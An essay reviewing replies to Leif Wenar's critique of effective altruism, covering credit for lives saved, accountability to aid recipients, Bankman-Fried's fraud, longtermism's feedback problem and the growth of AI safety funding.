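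The same goes for a donor deciding whether to buy nets. The decision should depend on what will happen with and without the gift, not on how much credit the donor gets. It would also be odd to stop donating because the credit belongs to a factory. One commenter divided the credit anyway, assuming that roughly 200,000 lives had been saved through GiveWell and that donors deserve one percent of the credit. That still leaves donors with credit for 2,000 lives, which is hardly "small".

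Cotton-Barratt thinks Wenar was nonetheless close to a real problem. When people each look only at the difference they make, too many of them can join the same project. Suppose that each of our two donors could instead have funded a separate programme with a 70 percent chance of saving a child. Each assumes the other will give to the joint programme, so each compares saving one life there with saving an expected 0.7 lives elsewhere, and stays with the joint programme. Together they save one child, but if they had funded the separate programmes they could have expected to save 1.4. Chappell agrees that people who are coordinating may need to ask what difference they make as a group, but he doesn't think Wenar was saying this, and readers' reports of Wenar's argument support his interpretation.

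Some commenters suggested using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. You imagine the contributors joining one at a time, work out what each adds on arrival, and average the results over every possible order. Of our two donors, whoever comes first adds nothing and whoever comes second adds one life, so each gets half. In the six-to-three case, the fifth judge to join decides the outcome, and each of the six is equally likely to be fifth, so each gets a sixth. The shares now add up properly. But in Parfit's rescue the method credits you with 25 lives, the same figure that led to the wrong choice before. So it can be a bad way to decide what to do, even though it divides credit well after the event.

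Wenar has a better point about manners. One reader of the letter imagined an aid worker who spends weeks handing out nets in the Ugandan heat, then watches an American in the tech industry take all the credit. Another doubted that GiveWell's donors think they acted alone, and suggested asking new ones. If many do think so, GiveWell would have reason to change its wording, though it could keep its estimate.

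### Who answers to the recipients?

Wenar says if we intervene in poor people's lives, we should ideally do it "by shifting our power to them and being accountable for our actions". His example is Aaron James, a philosopher and surfer who has been helping people he knows in Bali. Wenar thinks James is accountable to them the way we all are to people we love.

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, wrote a reply that Schliesser quotes and largely accepts on this point. Pettigrew complains that critics of EA too often offer no workable alternative. He argues that most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty, so people who help only where they have ties will "abandon those with the greatest need". In the comments, a reader called Matt protested that Wenar obviously wasn't telling everyone to befriend villagers in Bali. Matt said the point of the story was political, since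 James was trying to hand power to the people there. Schliesser answered that it was still a story about one man's heroic efforts.

Matt is probably right about what Wenar meant, and Schliesser is right that the story doesn't show how to do it on a larger scale. People in a poor inland district may never meet a visiting philosopher, and one EA Forum commenter noted that people in countries without beaches matter just as much. Projects among friends also have side effects. John Q observes that, by Wenar's reasoning, giving coastal villagers proper fishing nets might be worse for the fish than the occasional misuse of bed nets.

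Cash is a better test of the idea. The charity GiveDirectly sends money to poor people, who then decide what to buy, and one EA Forum commenter was disappointed that Wenar hadn't mentioned it. Giving cash does shift some power to recipients, but the charity still chooses the villages, and people it passes over have no vote. Wenar's other worries also apply to cash. Local staff stole some of GiveDirectly's money in the Congo, and one commenter expected that Wenar would fault the charity for not finding out how much harm this did.

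GiveWell thinks bed nets do many times as much good per dollar as cash, so a donor who switched to cash out of respect for recipients' choices might be letting more children die. Wenar could ask who decided what counts as good. Recipients' spending doesn't quite settle that question, because families who value nets highly may still wait for free ones, and the small children who benefit most don't control the household's money.

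Omnizoid barely addresses any of this. He mentions that the Against Malaria Foundation sends people to check whether nets are hanging up. Donors can learn from these checks whether their money worked, but they give a villager who objects to the programme no way to change it. Another EA Forum commenter dismissed local empowerment as vague and said that most local people can't make high-quality comparisons between programmes. That may be true, but people can report that the fish are disappearing without comparing programmes. Where governments run the net campaigns, citizens may be able to hold them somewhat accountable by complaining to an official or voting someone out, though this depends heavily on the government.

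In the open letter, Wenar also tells young EAs to ask whether they know enough to make recommendations on which other people's lives depend. One long reply accepted the question but added that they should also ask what would happen if they did nothing. It pointed out that the Global Fund, UNICEF and the American government had also been paying for nets, so if EAs know too little to do this, those funders do too.

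Many EA Forum users downvoted the letter, making it harder to find. One refused to read it until Wenar corrected the WIRED essay. Another argued that such outside criticism had mostly wasted the movement's time. Cotton-Barratt disagreed with much of the letter but felt bad about the downvotes, because an outsider who gets a lot wrong may still notice something insiders have stopped seeing. Chappell liked its section on good judgment but complained that Wenar had dismissed his objections as "extreme" without answering them. Wenar has continued to defend his case against EA, including on the podcast Philosophically Speaking.

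## Bankman-Fried, longtermism and money for AI safety

Wenar's essay came out the same week a New York judge sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. The essay attacks Bankman-Fried's philosophy to criticize the effective altruism movement, and a good record of distributing bed nets doesn't rebut that criticism.

### The fraud

Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. He promised customers that their money would be safe, then moved billions of dollars of it to Alameda, a hedge fund he controlled. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him a year later. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case. His petition also challenges an order to forfeit $11.02 billion,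 and the government's response was due on 16 November (EconoTimes, *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*, 2026).

Bankman-Fried's main argument on appeal was that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that people would eventually get their money back. The appeals court answered that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). Wenar asks whether EA teaches people to reason the way Bankman-Fried did.

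### Is Al Capone a fair comparison?

Omnizoid's comparison with a charity that got a gift from Al Capone is too kind to EA, because nobody supposes that a charity's advice led Capone into bootlegging. EA promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried was its most famous example, and a lunch he had with MacAskill as a college student influenced his choice of career.

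Bankman-Fried and the EA movement stayed close. He set up the Future Fund, which promised millions of dollars to nonprofits, according to Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist*, and MacAskill advised it. Axios' *The hit to effective altruism* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried was one of the largest donors in EA by the time FTX failed. EA therefore had much more to explain than a charity that had accepted a single donation from Capone.

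The EA Forum post *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* offers a better analogy. In it, Bankman-Fried is a fan of the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik who models himself on one of her heroines and gives $140 million to causes connected with her books. If Novik blamed herself for the fraud, a friend might gently tell her that it wasn't mostly about her. The post adds that FTX had spent more than $140 million on e-sports naming rights, and that people trusted the exchange far more because of claims about its audits than because of its founder's ideals.

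This at least allows that ideas may have inspired him. But Novik doesn't give students career advice or help a fan hand out his money. Critics went to the other extreme. The Intrinsic Perspective's *FTX* compares EA to Frankenstein and argues that Bankman-Fried "embodies the hardcore ideals of EA". That can't be the full explanation either, since plenty of people have earned to give without stealing from anyone.

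EA's leaders had also warned against this sort of conduct before the collapse. Omnizoid says they had urged respect for common-sense moral rules "repeatedly for years", and MacAskill's 2022 book warns that simple calculations in favour of harming people for the greater good are almost never right in practice. The book is stronger evidence than what EAs said after the collapse, such as the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's statement, quoted by Blockworks, that fraud is "not something that we ever support".

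Still, people who hear a warning can absorb it less well than the rest of the philosophy. Bankman-Fried said in 2022 that he would take, with some caveats, a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling everything good on Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying it all. The expected result is 2 × 0.51, or 1.02 Earths, slightly better than the one Earth we have. Someone who cares only about expected value will therefore accept the bet every time it is offered. After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

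A LessWrong commenter doubted that most EAs would take this bet, and pointed out that Bankman-Fried made terrible choices even by the standard of his own goals. So his failure doesn't show that the goals were bad. The commenter allowed one exception, Wenar's psychological suggestion that in Bankman-Fried's mind "good-for-me-now and good-for-everyone-always started to merge into one". This is the most plausible version of Wenar's charge, but it applies to anyone with grand aims and a lot of power, including revolutionaries and some technology founders.

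The claim that effective altruism corrupted Bankman-Fried also assumes that he sincerely believed in it. Axios concluded that he had professed his belief largely for selfish reasons. If so, the philosophy did less to corrupt him, and the movement's main failing was to improve a dishonest man's reputation. It's hard to know, because much of the evidence about his motives comes from him.

Omnizoid refers readers to Alex Strasser for a fuller defence, apparently meaning *A systematic response to FTX/SBF-based criticisms of EA* (December 2022). It rejects the arguments that EA makes scandals like FTX's more likely, implies that the ends justify the means, is inherently utilitarian, and can be used to justify anything. It concludes that we can learn little from the scandal about EA "as an intellectual project or a moral framework". One reader replied that EAs shouldn't retreat to the philosophy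 whenever someone criticises the community, because the community is part of EA and was closely connected with the failure. Strasser agreed, and welcomed changes to the movement.

That is a reasonable division, but it concedes more than omnizoid does. A moral view can be true even if believing it makes some people behave badly. Whether to build a movement around the view is a separate question, which EAs would normally settle by looking at the consequences. If recruiting ambitious young people to earn to give slightly raises the chance of an enormous fraud, that risk counts against the recruiting, though nobody has a good estimate of it. One EA Forum author argued after the sentencing that the movement needed to work out what had contributed to the crime, for the sake of integrity rather than public relations.

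### What the rebuttal leaves out

Omnizoid defends giving to global health but does not defend longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. His post mentions existential risk only as the subject of a long report by the researcher Wenar had belittled, and it does not mention AI. Some other defenders also skipped Wenar's criticism of longtermism. One EA Forum commenter only skimmed those pages because he found them so full of conjecture and vitriol.

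This gap is large because the argument for longtermist giving differs greatly from the argument for bed nets. Suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives the next century, and that spending $1 billion on safety lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The spending then saves a million lives in expectation, at $1,000 each, which is cheaper than bed nets. But nobody can measure a change of one in a million. If the true figure is one in a hundred million, each life costs $100,000 to save. If the project instead raises the risk by one in a million, the expected loss is a million lives.

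According to an EA Forum commenter who thought the point a good one, Wenar objects that longtermists get no feedback from results, so their work is speculation rather than evidence. "With so little feedback from outside", Wenar writes, the views that win inside EA are usually those that high-status members state most confidently. He was writing about EA's research in general, but the worry is most serious where no trial can show that a claim is wrong.

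Longtermists can answer that some disasters give no feedback until it is too late to use it. Nobody can run a randomised trial of preventing nuclear war, but few people conclude that governments shouldn't try to prevent one. People can still test parts of the work. A researcher can check whether a monitoring system catches an AI model that misbehaves, a health agency can check how quickly it detects a new virus, and forecasters can check whether their predictions were wrong.

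Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, relies partly on a forecast of this kind. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI and biosecurity work argues that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, and that people who took this possibility seriously early on look increasingly correct. If that is right, the case for funding AI safety hardly depends on the distant future. About eight billion people are alive now, so cutting the risk of their deaths by one in ten thousand would save 800,000 lives in expectation. At a cost of $1 billion, that is $1,250 per life.

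This is a good answer to the charge that longtermists ignore living people, but it answers only part of the charge about feedback. A correct forecast that AI will be powerful doesn't show that a given grant makes it safer, and a method that works on today's models may fail on later ones. It can even be unclear whether a grant helps or harms. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, partly to gain influence over its approach to safety, and EAs still argue about whether that helped. By contrast, GiveWell can be confident that bed nets help even if it is badly wrong about how much.

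### Schliesser on institutions

Schliesser separates the charities from the movement more sharply than either Wenar or omnizoid. He is willing to grant that GiveWell does net good, and sees no reason to criticise people who donate to it or work there. He doubts that EA as a movement does net good. He says it "went all in on SBF" and thinks it now serves the interests of billionaires and of academics who need research jobs. He also worries that some careers people take up in order to give may harm the world's poorest.

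Schliesser's alternative is political. South Korea was very poor half a century ago and became rich within a generation, despite a corrupt and cruel dictatorship for part of that time. He is fairly confident that foreign charity was not among the main causes. He therefore thinks the drowning child is a poor model for development. We don't ask how the child got into the pond, but poor countries may be poor partly because of past injustice and rules that rich countries help to maintain. Jeremy Bentham's nineteenth-century followers campaigned for education, free trade, fair courts and representative government, and Schliesser thinks many of these causes could still do more good than direct giving.

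Some EAs have long said something similar. One commenter on the Forum noted that the West didn't get rich through marginal health programmes and asked why anyone expects Sierra Leone to. But a donor with $5,000 can't work out from South Korea's success how to repeat it elsewhere. Reforms can also hurt people. Wenar has proposed that rich countries stop buying natural resources from regimes that in effect steal them from their citizens. In the comments, Chris Armstrong objected that research on sanctions shows how badly cutting off trade can hurt the poor, and that Wenar hasn't engaged with it. Schliesser agreed that the proposal wasn't very helpful when judged by its consequences.

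Institutional reform has much the same feedback problem as longtermism. Historians can compare countries, but a campaigner for better courts may never learn whether the campaign made a difference. Anyone who rejects AI safety work because no trial can test it should object equally to the reforms on Schliesser's list. Some AI safety work is also political in the way he wants. For example, Coefficient Giving recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

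### Where the money goes

EA's reputation matters to AI safety because donors connected with EA pay for much of the field. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Another such funder, Longview, which advises donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

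More money may be coming. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but it is a recruitment post, and these hopes are not commitments. It also says that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

Wenar's complaint about groupthink has more force for AI safety funding than for bed nets, since so much depends on the judgment of so few people. A Coefficient Giving grant now typically needs active sign-off from one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Such speed leaves outsiders less time to object, though it makes sense if the danger is a few years away, and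 a slow committee can also share a mistaken assumption.

Bankman-Fried did not create EA's interest in AI. One EA Forum commenter pointed out that the essay gets the chronology wrong, because Holden Karnofsky was working at Open Philanthropy and people aligned with EA were on OpenAI's board before the Future Fund existed.

Opponents of AI caution nevertheless seem to have welcomed the essay. Another commenter reported that Guillaume Verdon, a leader of the "effective accelerationist" movement to advance AI as fast as possible, had linked to it on X with the words "It's over. We won". The commenter took this to mean that Wenar had permanently discredited efforts to slow AI down. The four-word post is weak evidence for that, and Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has since grown about sixfold.

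It would also be a bad inference, because whether advanced AI is dangerous doesn't depend on whether Bankman-Fried stole from his customers, or on what people in Mozambique do with mosquito nets. SusanC, a commenter on Schliesser's post, thought that billionaires and fraudsters had captured EA and that it had come to resemble an apocalyptic cult centred on AI risk. She was also astonished at how slowly governments were moving to regulate AI.
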